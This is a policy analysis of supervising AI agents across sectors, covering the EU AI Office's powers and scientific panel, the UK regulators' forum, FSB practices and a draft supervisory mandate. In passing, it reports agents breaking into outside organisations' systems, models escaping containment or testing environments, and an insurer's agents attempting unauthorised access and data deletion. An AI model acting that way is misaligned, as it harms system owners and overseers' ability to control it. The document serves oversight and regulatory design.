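The British and American AI institutes test models only with the developer's consent, but the EU AI Office has legal powers under the AI Act of 2024. The Act makes systemic risk a subject of supervision and gives the Office powers over general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build on. It also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can issue warnings. The Act applies across industries and covers any company that offers a model in the EU, even from abroad. Supporters can fairly argue that Europe would not have to create an ecosystem-level supervisor from nothing.

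Unlike the UK institute, the Office also has powers and a legal check similar to a bank supervisor's. It can demand access, issue binding decisions and impose fines, and a company can challenge it at the EU's Court of Justice.

### An office inside the Commission

The Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*, makes the Office a function of the European Commission, the EU's executive, rather than a separate agency. The Commission set it up in January 2024 within its department for digital policy. Some of the Office's units deal with AI safety and compliance, while others promote AI research and the use of AI in industry.

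In 2025 the Commission put the Office's staff at more than 125, including those who promote AI. A newer official count is hard to find. The UK institute, which has no law to enforce, was about the same size. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act this July. It entitles the Office to "adequate resources" but does not specify a number.

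*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* reports that the Commission has already faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026). In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories explain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to have the capacity to check those declarations, for example on computing power and test results.

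### The first four months of enforcement

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55, which requires them to assess and reduce such risks and report serious incidents. The Office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on someone else's model.

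The summer's incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems, presented a harder case. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson declared the Act "fully enforced" and mentioned the power to recall models, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

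The scientific panel met that day and then contributed its own questions. The companies had to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. The formal questions came weeks after the public incidents, although that is a reasonable pace for a legal investigation.

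### How the panel raises an alarm

The European Commission announced the scientific panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, and most work in universities. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), at least four-fifths of them must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein.

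Article 10 of that regulation bars members from any employment or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence. They must also declare their interests, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. The rule is less clear about a member whose organisation has such a contract. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, co-founded Apollo Research, which has agreed to place a team inside OpenAI. The secretariat would have to judge whether he could work on a matter involving OpenAI. The panel is less independent of the body it advises than of the industry, because the AI Office runs the secretariat jointly with the Commission's research centre, and the Commission appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation.

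A formal alarm is called a qualified alert, and it goes through these steps:

1. Members decide to prepare an alert, which they can do at any time without being asked (Article 7 of the implementing regulation).
2. They need reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the conditions for the Act's systemic-risk class. Both grounds are in Article 90 of the Act, set out in the European Commission's *Article 90*.
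3. At least a simple majority of the members, 31 if all 60 seats are filled, must approve it (Article 18 of the implementing regulation). The alert must state the facts, the reasons and a contact at the company.
4. The Office has two weeks to decide what to do (Article 19). It can ask for more information, and the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel supplies it.
5. The Office either closes the alert or informs the AI Board, where the member states sit, and starts to use its powers. In the second case, three panel members advise the Commission on the measures.

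Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, so its only firm duty is to assess the alert and decide whether to use them. Article 19 does not require it to explain why it has closed an alert, although the Office must give reasons when it refuses to obtain a company's documents for the panel.

A third of the panel's members, or 20, can authorise a request for a company's documents, but only the member in charge of the task and two colleagues may read them. At least 28 of the 31 members needed for an alert would therefore have to vote without seeing the documents. Under the regulation, members are also paid only for tasks that the Office has requested, so an alert on their own initiative would apparently be unpaid.

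The panel does not seem to have issued an alert yet. The European Commission mentions none on its page about the panel, updated on 5 November, or in its account of the meeting on 23 November. This is fairly weak evidence, because the rules on what the secretariat must publish don't name alerts. An alert about the summer's incidents would have added little anyway, since the Office was already investigating.

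### Questions, tests and fines

Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information from a model's provider. If these don't show whether the provider has complied, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets the Office evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. The Commission can request access to the model through its programming interface or source code, and can appoint outside experts, including members of the panel, to run the tests. Before requesting access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards.

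Article 93 lets the Commission request changes, up to a model's withdrawal. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in sales, the ceiling would be $1.5 billion. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing access or giving misleading answers.

### What the Digital Omnibus moved to Brussels

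A model is only one part of an agent. The Act calls the finished product an AI system, and national authorities supervise most AI systems. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, gave the Office exclusive competence over two kinds. The first is systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The second is systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the change in practice to 2 August.

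The Office therefore supervises an agent that OpenAI builds on its own model, while Dutch authorities would supervise one that a Dutch company builds on the same model. Even when one company makes both the model and the system built on it, the new Article 75 leaves several kinds of system to national authorities, including those in regulated products such as medical devices, safety systems in critical infrastructure, and certain systems that financial institutions provide. Failures in many of these systems could disrupt a hospital, a power supply or a bank.

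The Office gained powers much like a bank examiner's over the systems it supervises. Under Article 75a, it can order a company to explain a system, give access to it, preserve data, and admit inspectors, who may copy records and question staff. Article 75b lets it make a company's promises binding. Article 75c lets it impose fines and, if a company refuses to cooperate, penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. Inspectors can enter only premises in the EU, but many of the engineers they would want to question work in California.

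### Who answers for two agents from different companies

The Act places duties on those who provide models and those who provide or use AI systems. Suppose that one company's shopping agents and another company's pricing agents drive each other into the kind of price cycle Reid and colleagues describe. The model developers must assess risks from the use of their models, but neither developer can test the other's agents, and the Act defines systemic risk in terms of a model's capabilities. The companies that built the agents have few duties, because shopping is not among the uses the Act lists as high-risk. They must tell people that they are dealing with an AI and avoid certain banned practices. The businesses that use the agents have even fewer duties. Everyone may have complied with the Act, in which case the Office has no infringement to pursue.

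The Office can still put the same questions to several developers and compare their answers, which no developer could do alone. The panel's listed expertise includes "emergent systemic risks", and one member, Karl Tuyls, has long studied how groups of agents learn. But the panel's initial work covers model evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, dangerous weapons and loss of control, with no separate strand on interaction between agents. According to Uuk, the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents industry and civil society, was still discussing in November whether to take up AI agents as a topic.

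Even a single agent may fall outside the Act if its developer hasn't released it. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this question about models that escape from a testing environment, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach. A company could argue that Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission could reply that Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks from a model's development. If the company's reading is right, the Office would have no authority over some of the agents most likely to behave unpredictably.

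### An alert and an ESRB warning

The panel resembles the European Systemic Risk Board in one respect, since both bodies raise alarms that somebody else must act on.

| | Qualified alert | ESRB warning |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Suspicion that a general-purpose model poses a concrete EU-level risk or belongs in the systemic-risk class | A significant risk to the EU's financial system |
| Who decides | A majority of the panel's scientists | A board led by central bankers, with a two-thirds vote to publish |
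| Addressee | The AI Office, which can act on the company directly | The EU, its governments and financial authorities |
| Duty to respond | A decision within two weeks of a complete alert, with no stated duty to give reasons | None; only a recommendation requires the recipient to act or explain |

The panel's alert would go to a better recipient than the ESRB's warning does, because the office can question a company straight away, whereas Austria took years to adopt binding limits after its ESRB warning. But the conditions for issuing an ESRB warning are better suited to an ecosystem of agents. The warning can concern a risk for which no single firm is responsible, such as rising household debt, while the panel has to name a model.

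The Commission could fairly easily fix the lack of published reasons by amending its own implementing regulation to require them. But Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act itself to broaden the grounds for an alert, so that the panel could raise one about an agent platform or about how several companies' agents interact.

### Working with national authorities

The AI Board has one representative from each member state. It advises and coordinates but cannot give orders. Its ordinary meetings are too far apart to be useful in an emergency. Members compared their experience of market surveillance at the tenth meeting, on 18 November, and the next is due in early March.

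The Office works day to day with the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale. If one of them suspects an infringement involving a system that the Office supervises, it can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office must reply within four months that it will act, or explain why it won't. Unlike the panel, national authorities thus have a right to reasons, though they may wait about eight times as long for an answer. They also help the Office with inspections and can ask to borrow the panel's experts. Before the Office restricts or withdraws a system, it must notify the authority for each market concerned.

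The split in supervision between the AI Office and national authorities is awkward when agents from different companies interact. If OpenAI's own agent and a Dutch company's agent cause harm together, the Office supervises OpenAI's agent and the Dutch authorities supervise the other. The two regulators must cooperate, but neither can give orders to both companies.

### The faulty update in Europe

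The purchasing platform in the scenario rents its model from another company and has far fewer than 45 million users, so the AI Office doesn't supervise it. That falls to the national authorities in every country where hospitals are missing deliveries. They would struggle to name a duty the company has broken, because a purchasing agent is probably not a high-risk system, and most duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027. General market surveillance law lets them act against a product that poses a serious risk to health, but legislators wrote it mainly for physical goods.

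The Office can contact the model's developer, who will answer that the model hasn't changed. A qualified alert would require 31 scientists to suspect the model, even though it is the only component still working. The Office could help most that morning by informally sharing what it learns from complaints. If hospitals in four countries used its complaint tool and named the same platform, its staff could see the pattern before any national authority did, and pass it on. But staff would have to read the complaints as they arrived, which the Act doesn't require.

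Europe would do better if the company had built the model as well as the platform, because the Office would be responsible for the system across the whole EU and could demand an explanation and the platform's records the same day. To have the update withdrawn, the Office would still need to show an infringement or a serious risk. It would normally have to give the company at least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases on grounds such as health and safety. That exception should cover a hospital without insulin but probably not an empty cash machine.

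## Leaving supervision to sectoral regulators who cooperate

Each of the four proposals so far would create or enlarge a supervisor. The fifth would leave supervision of agents to existing sectoral regulators, who would cooperate where their responsibilities overlap.

One argument for this approach is that sectoral regulators already understand the sectors in which agents can cause harm. The insurer Allianz uses seven specialised agents to process a single claim for spoiled food, according to *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators. If such agents wrongly refuse a claim, an insurance supervisor already knows what counts as a fair refusal, what records the insurer must keep and which manager is responsible. An ecosystem-level supervisor would have to learn this or ask the insurance supervisor.

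Sectoral regulators can also limit damage without knowing its cause. Since March 2025, British regulators have required banks to be able to keep important services running through severe disruption, within limits the banks set in advance. A bank that can book cash deliveries by telephone when its agents fail doesn't need to know how those agents depend on others. If hospitals and large shops had to meet the same requirement, a failure at an agent platform would do much less harm.

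Creating a new body may also be premature. Reid and colleagues found few systems of deliberately connected agents in mid-2026, and the DRCF reported in March that most agents in use worked under close supervision and took only a few steps, such as submitting an expense claim. A legislature that set up a supervisor now would have to guess what the supervisor should measure. In the meantime, separate regulators can try different rules, and a bad rule for banks does not bind hospitals. But findings about how agents are used date quickly. July's attack on Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent showed a good deal about what agents can now do, though little about ordinary commercial use.

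### Four regulators and no statute

The DRCF began in 2020 as a voluntary forum (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). Its members are the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the FCA, the communications regulator Ofcom, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). To explain why they need to cooperate, the DRCF gives the hypothetical example of a large retailer whose agent recommends products, books deliveries and arranges refunds, and so could concern all four regulators.

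| Regulator | Remit | Why the retailer's agent might concern it |
|---|---|---|
| ICO | Personal data | It decides on its own who gets credit or a loyalty discount |
| FCA | Financial services | It recommends store credit or insurance |
| Ofcom | Communications and online safety | It searches several websites, which could make it a search service under the Online Safety Act |
| CMA | Competition and consumer protection | It affects whether customers get refunds, and it connects to agents that adjust prices |

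Only the forum's members have legal powers, so its chief executive, Kate Jones, cannot give them orders. In December 2021 a House of Lords committee recommended putting the forum on a statutory footing, but it remains voluntary. It is therefore weaker than a statutory council such as FSOC, which can at least oblige a regulator to reply to its recommendations.

The forum sets its priorities in an annual work plan, and MLex's *UK digital regulators to focus on agentic AI, smart data, cybersecurity* lists three of them. (Smart data schemes let customers share the data one company holds about them with another company.) In April 2024 the forum also announced a pilot advice service, the AI and Digital Hub, for companies whose questions fell within more than one regulator's remit. The retailer in the example could have asked one question there instead of four. The advice was informal, so it helped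 companies understand the law but didn't change it.

### The forum's work on agents

In October 2025 the forum replaced the pilot with a Thematic Innovation Hub, which covers one subject at a time, starting with AI agents. Businesses and researchers had until 6 November to describe the legal uncertainties they faced, particularly over liability, data protection and copyright, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum opened consultation as part of inquiry*. The forum then scheduled roundtables in London and Edinburgh for February 2026 and published its paper on 31 March.

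In that paper, the four regulators agree that existing law applies to agents and that a company remains responsible for what its agents do. They suggest mapping multi-agent systems to make it easier to establish who caused an error, and setting clear thresholds at which an agent must ask a person for approval. They also recognise the problem that an ecosystem-level supervisor would be meant to solve, which is that harm can arise across a network "even if individual agents appear benign" and is then hard to detect or attribute.

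However, none of the four regulators is responsible for monitoring that network. The DRCF limits the paper to risks that its members have a mandate to address, and warns readers not to treat it as any member's policy. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* concludes that agents expose gaps that sector-based regulation was not built to address. This conclusion is compatible with the regulators' view, since four sets of rules can all apply to one agent and still leave nobody responsible for what thousands of agents do together.

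The forum now wants more feedback from industry and a coordinated framework for agents, according to MLex's *Closer coordination on agentic AI adoption, risks sought by UK digital regulators* (2026). In April, Jones said the hub had achieved exactly what it set out to do, which was to be a bridge between innovators and regulators (DRCF, 2026). She was assessing her own project, and on dialogue alone. No independent evaluation seems to have shown yet whether the hub's advice has made any company's agents safer.

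Australia has a similar body, the Digital Platform Regulators Forum, which brings together the regulators for competition, communications, online safety and privacy. It is also voluntary, and it has published joint papers on large language models. Unlike the British forum, it does not include a financial regulator, so a failure that stopped payments would affect a sector it does not represent. Both forums share ideas with counterparts in countries such as Ireland and the Netherlands through the International Network for Digital Regulation Cooperation, to which they belong. The network has no authority over companies.

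### Twelve practices for banks and insurers

Financial authorities have given firms more detailed advice about agents. On 10 June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which national financial authorities coordinate, put 12 practices out for consultation in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Four concern the whole organisation, including board oversight and clear responsibility for AI. Six cover the life of an AI system, from the first risk assessment to testing, monitoring and human oversight. The last two cover cyber security and dependence on outside suppliers. The FSB offers the practices as a "menu" rather than an international standard, and expects large and highly connected institutions to do more than small ones.

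The final version followed on 15 October. The FSB now wants firms to decide in advance, according to risk, when an agent must seek human approval, as The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports. It also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason like people and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. The change is sensible because a manager can assume that a human buyer would question a ninth delivery of gloves, but an agent might place the order without asking.

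One of the FSB's cases shows why such advice is useful. A large life insurer found in testing that its agents were vulnerable to manipulation and could try to access systems without permission, and one tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). A firm can find and fix that kind of fault on its own.

The FSB also expects responsible adoption by individual institutions to reduce risks to the financial system. It probably will, since fewer faulty agents mean fewer faults to spread. But a bank that follows all 12 practices can check only its own reliance on a model provider, so supervisors would still have to collect the banks' figures and add them up to see how much banks together rely on each provider.

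Sectoral supervisors can also leave gaps within their own sector. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 US bank regulators replaced their long-standing guidance on how banks should test and monitor models, and left generative and agentic AI out of the new version. The EU's securities regulator is stricter and holds investment firms fully responsible for algorithms they buy from others.

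Such responsibility is easier to assign than to enforce. In a benchmark of failed tasks that Ren and colleagues cite, the best method identified the agent at fault in 53.5 percent of runs, but found the decisive mistake in only 14.2 percent. A supervisor can still see from an order record what a trading agent bought, but can no longer see why. The supplier may also have updated the model since the firm validated it.

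### Simulating a herd

The Bank of England is doing something closer to macroprudential supervision of agents. In March 2026, its Financial Policy Committee did not think firms were yet using advanced AI in ways that posed systemic risk, but it expected the risk to increase, perhaps rapidly. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

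Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected this in a letter the committee published in April (Insurance Journal, 2026). She described plans to work with other countries' authorities on simulations to test whether trading agents would herd, all selling at once in a crisis and making it worse.

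The simulations could also test a remedy. According to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*, Breeden suggested exploring how an agent's objective function, the goal it tries to maximise, could take account of public policy. For example, an agent might lose points for selling into a falling market. But a firm whose agent held back while its rivals sold would lose money, so few firms would adopt such a goal unless a regulator required every firm to.

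Breeden also thinks that having a human in the loop for every action is "unlikely to be realistic", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. Her view is consistent with the FSB's final advice, which reserves human approval for riskier actions. But that approach works less well when agents sell as a herd, because no single sale need look risky enough to trigger a review. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a related concern among members that agents may act too fast for existing escalation procedures and kill switches.

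This work supports the sectoral approach, because a supervisor that knows how markets behave in a crisis can build a better simulation than a general AI agency could. But the Bank has a legal duty to protect the stability of the whole financial system. Few regulators of hospitals or shops have a comparable duty, so agreeing to cooperate would not by itself lead them to run such simulations.

### Where voluntary cooperation runs out

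Members of a forum can use the information they are free to share to compare what they have learned about a new kind of agent, agree on common definitions, and publish consistent guidance for companies. Two of the DRCF's members, the CMA and the ICO, cooperated successfully in this way when Google planned to remove third-party cookies, which track people across websites, from its Chrome browser. The change promised more privacy but could have strengthened Google's position in advertising. In February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google. The two regulators had aligned their aims through discussion, but the commitments depended on the CMA's own powers.

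Confidential information is harder to share. British law makes it an offence for regulators' staff to disclose much of what they learn about a company, except for permitted purposes. A forum of regulators also has no power of its own to demand data. The FCA can require a bank to list the agents it uses, but it can't require the same list from a hospital to complete a map of agents across sectors.

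Disputes can also go unresolved. Suppose the FCA wants platforms to keep detailed logs for years so it can reconstruct bad decisions, while the ICO wants them to delete customers' data sooner. The two would probably compromise, but if they didn't, no one in the forum could settle the dispute. A forum, like a council, also cannot supervise an agent platform that falls outside every member's remit.

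### Risks that no single supplier created

Reed and colleagues argue that the problems start before the regulated firm begins using its agent. Sectoral rules are based on the assumption that the firm knows the risks of its business and can control them, but an agent's suppliers may keep what they know secret for commercial reasons, or may not know that they have created a risk. Some risks come from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and appear only when the firm uses the agent. A regulator that questions only the bank or the hospital is therefore questioning the party least able to explain the failure.

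They propose bringing suppliers into existing regulation and giving each one duties that match what it knows and can prevent, while the user remains primarily responsible. Microsoft helped fund the research, but that does not obviously explain the proposal, which would put more duties on companies like Microsoft.

The argument covers only part of the ecosystem problem, because these interactions occur inside one agent's supply chain. Better information from suppliers would help a shop understand its own purchasing agent, but not how other companies' agents will react to it.

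### Amending the laws that exist

Defenders of the sectoral approach can reply that legislators can close a gap by amending the law that governs an existing regulator, without creating a new institution. Until April 2025, for instance, the CMA had to go to court to enforce most consumer law. Since then, a 2024 act has let it decide for itself whether a company has broken that law and impose fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. The CMA already had the staff and experience to use these powers.

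Similar amendments could require agent platforms to answer questions from any regulator whose firms they serve. The amendments could also let regulators share full incident reports and require them to consult one another when an incident affects more than one sector. British financial authorities can already oversee technology suppliers that the Treasury has named as critical to finance, and legislators could give health regulators a similar power.

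Amending sectoral statutes works well for gaps that people have already noticed. It works less well for agents, which keep moving into new uses, because each amendment has to wait until someone sees the need and the legislature finds time. The amendments would also have to name a lead regulator and somebody to combine the data, so that platforms don't face a separate set of duties in every sector. The result would be close to a statutory council or a small agency. Starting with amendments may still be cheaper, since legislators could stop if the early ones proved sufficient.

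### The scenario without a new supervisor

Suppose the purchasing platform's faulty update reaches British customers, and the only joint body is the DRCF. The banks report missing cash deliveries to the FCA and the Bank of England. The hospitals report missing insulin to the health service, which has no seat in the forum. The shops have no regulator to tell about their empty shelves. The ICO has no breach of personal data to investigate, and Ofcom has no network failure to investigate. The CMA might look into the suppliers' rising prices, but it would find no agreement to raise them, only agents responding to what looked like real demand.

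The banks probably cope best, because they have rehearsed losing an important service. By noon they are booking cash by telephone. A hospital with a similar plan orders insulin the same way. If enough customers have such plans, nobody needs to diagnose the fault that morning, and the platform company has time to find it.

But each organisation tested its plan alone. When hundreds of customers call the same suppliers in the same hour, the lines jam, and the shops' calls compete with the hospitals'. The suppliers' selling agents are still raising prices because nobody has told their operators that the surge is false. Somebody at the FCA may call the health service to compare what they know, and the two might identify the platform by early afternoon, but nothing obliges them to talk. If they do, they can tell their own banks and hospitals to disconnect, but neither can order the company to restore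 the old version for everyone else.

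## Whether a law can define stability for AI agents

A supervisor of AI agents across sectors will need a legal mandate, and the financial mandates it might copy rely on the term "stability". Supporters of a new body believe legislators can write a workable mandate for AI agents, as they have for banks and power grids. Sceptics reply that stability has no agreed meaning for agents. They expect a mandate to be either empty, because nobody could show that the supervisor had failed, or unlimited, because almost any effect of AI could count as a threat.

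Sceptics of a legal definition can point to the EU's AI Act, which defines systemic risk partly by harm to "society as a whole". *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* (Palumbo, 2026) argues that this wording makes the category open-ended. It could include unemployment and inequality, which no supervisor of software could prevent. Palumbo also finds no unified theory of society as one interconnected system, so regulators have no agreed way to tell which failures would threaten it.

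### The wording of five mandates

Drafters can choose from the approaches in five existing laws. Govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* sets out FSOC's purposes, and govinfo's *Title 16—Conservation* defines "reliable operation" for the American power grid. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) states the ESRB's mission, and the *Bank of England Act 1998* sets the objectives of Britain's Financial Policy Committee (FPC). The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines systemic risk.

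| Mandate | What it protects | From what | How anyone would recognise failure | Growth or innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSOC | US financial stability | Trouble at large, connected financial firms; threats from outside finance | No measure; each voting member signs a yearly statement on whether enough is being done | Competitiveness appears beside stability in the duty to advise Congress |
| ESRB | The EU's financial system, and through it the wider economy | Disruption with serious economic consequences | Widespread financial distress; a dashboard of indicators | Part of the mission |
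| FPC | The resilience of the UK financial system | Risks to the whole system or a significant part, such as too much debt | No measure; the committee judges | Second to stability, with a limit on measures that would harm growth |
| Reliable operation | The high-voltage grid | Sudden disturbances and unexpected equipment failures | Instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading failure | None in the definition |
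| AI Act | The EU market, health, safety, rights and society | Risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models | No measure of harm; a computing threshold helps to identify the models | Among the Act's general aims |

The British act defines systemic risk as a risk to the stability of the financial system, but leaves "stability" undefined. The section on FSOC's purposes doesn't define it either. FSOC's members must take a position every year in signed statements, but these are opinions rather than measurements. The ESRB's wording is more useful for AI agents because it is based on the harm a financial disruption could do outside finance.

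The AI Act ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) objects that decades of research on finance have focused on how components interact rather than on the properties of a single component. The Act's definition could include a huge model that few people use but exclude a modest one used in thousands of hospitals.

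In November 2025 the EU's General Court also refused to apply the financial meaning of “systemic risk” to the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms. Amazon had argued that its store could not pose systemic risks because, unlike a bank, it was not part of a system of connected institutions. Palumbo explains in *What makes a risk “systemic”?* that the court held a platform's risks to be systemic if they could affect a significant part of the EU's population, whether or not they spread between companies. The ruling doesn't settle the meaning of the AI Act, but legislators who want to cover only failures that spread should write that into the law.

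### Why engineers can test the electricity definition

The electricity statute requires operators to keep the high-voltage grid within its thermal, voltage and stability limits, so that a sudden loss of equipment does not set off a cascade. Engineers can calculate each limit. A line's thermal limit, for example, is the current it can carry without overheating. "Stability" has a narrow meaning here, roughly that generators hundreds of miles apart stay synchronized after a disturbance. An engineer can remove one line at a time from a computer model of the grid and check whether the rest stays within its limits. The statute leaves the numbers to NERC's standards and the utilities' own studies.

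The law also limits what the standards cover. It excludes local distribution, where most power cuts begin, so a neighbourhood blackout is not evidence that the standards have failed. It gives NERC and FERC no authority to set standards for adequacy, which FERC describes as the ability to supply enough electricity to meet customers' needs.

Even the electricity definition depends on the accuracy of the engineers' model. The Ohio lines that sagged into trees in 2003 were within their rated load, so checking the load alone would have missed the danger. Nobody has such a model for AI agents. A law for agents can borrow the form of the electricity definition (a boundary, a trigger and a forbidden outcome) but not its physical limits.

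Agents will also fail in ways nobody predicted, so recovery matters as much as prevention, and a mandate for agents needs to cover both. The Congressional Research Service's *Electric Reliability and Power System Resilience* distinguishes reliability, which the mandatory grid standards cover, from resilience, the ability to adapt to disruptions and recover quickly.

### Goals that nobody can measure

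Financial regulators have never had a goal as easy to test. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, write that regulators describe their macroprudential task in abstract terms such as "ensure financial stability", and that the aims of their most important actions emerge only during a crisis, under political leaders.

Crises are also rare. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a database in which a typical developed country is in a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. If each year carried the same independent risk, an agency head who served for seven years would have about an 85 percent chance of never seeing one, even if the agency did nothing useful. Each crisis differs in its details, so supervisors tend to learn only afterwards which data mattered. If they tried to watch for every threat, most of their warnings would be false alarms.

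Picking something easier to measure creates another problem, because a statistical pattern tends to break down once authorities use it for control (Goodhart's law). If a supervisor judged stability by the number of agent platforms in each sector, one company could raise the count by opening three platforms that all ran on the same model.

Rarity is less of a problem for agents, because popular AI services go down far more often than banking systems do. Each outage shows whether customers can manage without the service. Small outages may be a poor guide to a large one, but they would give a supervisor some evidence without a 43-year wait.

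### A draft mandate

The draft below is an illustration with invented numbers, and no legislature is considering it. It names what has to keep working instead of using the word "stability".

> The supervisor's purpose is to keep these essential functions available when AI agents fail: payments and cash, medicines and urgent care, food, power, water, and communications.

This clause follows the ESRB's example in basing its test on harm outside the supervised system. If half of all agent platforms went bankrupt but hospitals and shops could still get their supplies, the supervisor would have no reason to act. Only the legislature could add to the list, which avoids the problem with "society as a whole".

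> The mandate covers failures that reach several organisations through a shared model, platform or service, through agents reacting to one another, through a fault passing between agents, or through a similar route. The cause may be an accident or an attack, at home or abroad.

The words "or in a similar way" leave the list of causes open. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), which works through scenarios in smart power grids and social welfare, finds that such risks arise in widely different patterns, so a complete list would soon be out of date. An open list of causes is acceptable because the list of functions is closed. Cecchetti and colleagues name five usual sources of systemic risk in finance, which offer some guidance on what to look for. Common exposures, interconnectedness and a lack of substitutes fit agents well. The other two, heavy borrowing and a mismatch between debts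 that fall due quickly and assets that take longer to turn into cash, are mostly about money. The reference to attacks follows American electricity law, which includes cybersecurity incidents, and the reference to causes abroad follows the British act.

> A failure is serious if it interrupts an essential function for at least 100,000 people for longer than that function's time limit, or will probably do so unless somebody acts.

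Sectoral regulators would set the time limits, perhaps two hours for card payments and a day for most medicines. The figure of 100,000 is arbitrary, but legislators can argue about it in public and a court can check it against records. The supervisor must be able to act on a forecast because, as Reed and colleagues argue, reviewing past failures becomes an ineffective way to manage risk once AI acts autonomously.

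Hacker and colleagues would use broader criteria: the scale of the damage, harm to a group beyond the sum of individual harms, irreversibility, and complexity that lets effects cascade. A real statute should include irreversibility, perhaps by setting a much lower threshold where people could die. A court would find it harder to decide whether harm to a group exceeded the sum of individual harms.

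> The supervisor shall aim to ensure that the loss or faulty update of any one model, platform or shared service does not cause a serious failure.

This clause applies the grid's single-failure rule to agents. It also addresses the objection that the mandate would be empty, because in any year an exercise or an ordinary outage could show that the supervisor had not met its goal.

> The supervisor may not act on defects confined to one organisation, on the content of lawful speech, or on prices and market shares as such.

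Other authorities already deal with product defects and competition. The words "as such" bring a price spiral among shopping agents under the mandate if it leaves hospitals or shops unable to buy supplies. The exclusion for speech responds to a problem with the Digital Services Act. The Act requires platforms to reduce risks to values such as civic discourse, which Griffin (2025) calls vaguely defined and contestable in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*. If agents spread a false rumour about a bank, the supervisor could help keep payments running but could not remove the rumour.

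With these exclusions, the draft leaves discrimination and false statements by AI on a large scale to other laws, which may be weak. Both can do great harm without interrupting anything, and Hacker and colleagues want systemic risk to include them. However, including them would make the mandate much harder to limit.

> Subject to its main purpose, the supervisor shall support innovation and competition in AI agents.

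The British act also puts growth second. It requires the Treasury to tell the committee each year what the government's economic policy is, so the act doesn't have to define that policy. In 2020, the policy included innovation and competitiveness where they did not conflict with the committee's main objective, according to the Bank of England (2020). FSOC's duty to advise Congress does not rank competitiveness and stability in this way.

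The draft leaves out another part of the British act, which does not let the committee pursue stability in ways it thinks would significantly damage the financial sector's contribution to long-term growth. Companies could claim that almost any limit on a popular model would slow growth, so a similar clause would encourage them to fight every decision on that ground. The act also requires the committee to consider whether a burden is proportionate to its benefits, which is a better safeguard for a new supervisor.

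### Three cases

The draft covers the purchasing platform's faulty update because the customers share a platform, the suppliers' agents react to the false demand, and medicines, cash and food are all on the list. But by noon no patient may have missed a dose, and the ATMs may still hold some cash. The supervisor can act then only because the threshold includes a probable interruption. Officials would have to estimate how many patients rely on hospitals that are about to run out of medicines, which they can do from stock records. If the platform served only a few dozen small shops, they would leave the problem to the company and its customers.

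The existing definitions fit this case poorly. A financial supervisor might be interested in the missing cash but not the missing insulin. The AI Act's definition would not apply either, because the model was not at fault.

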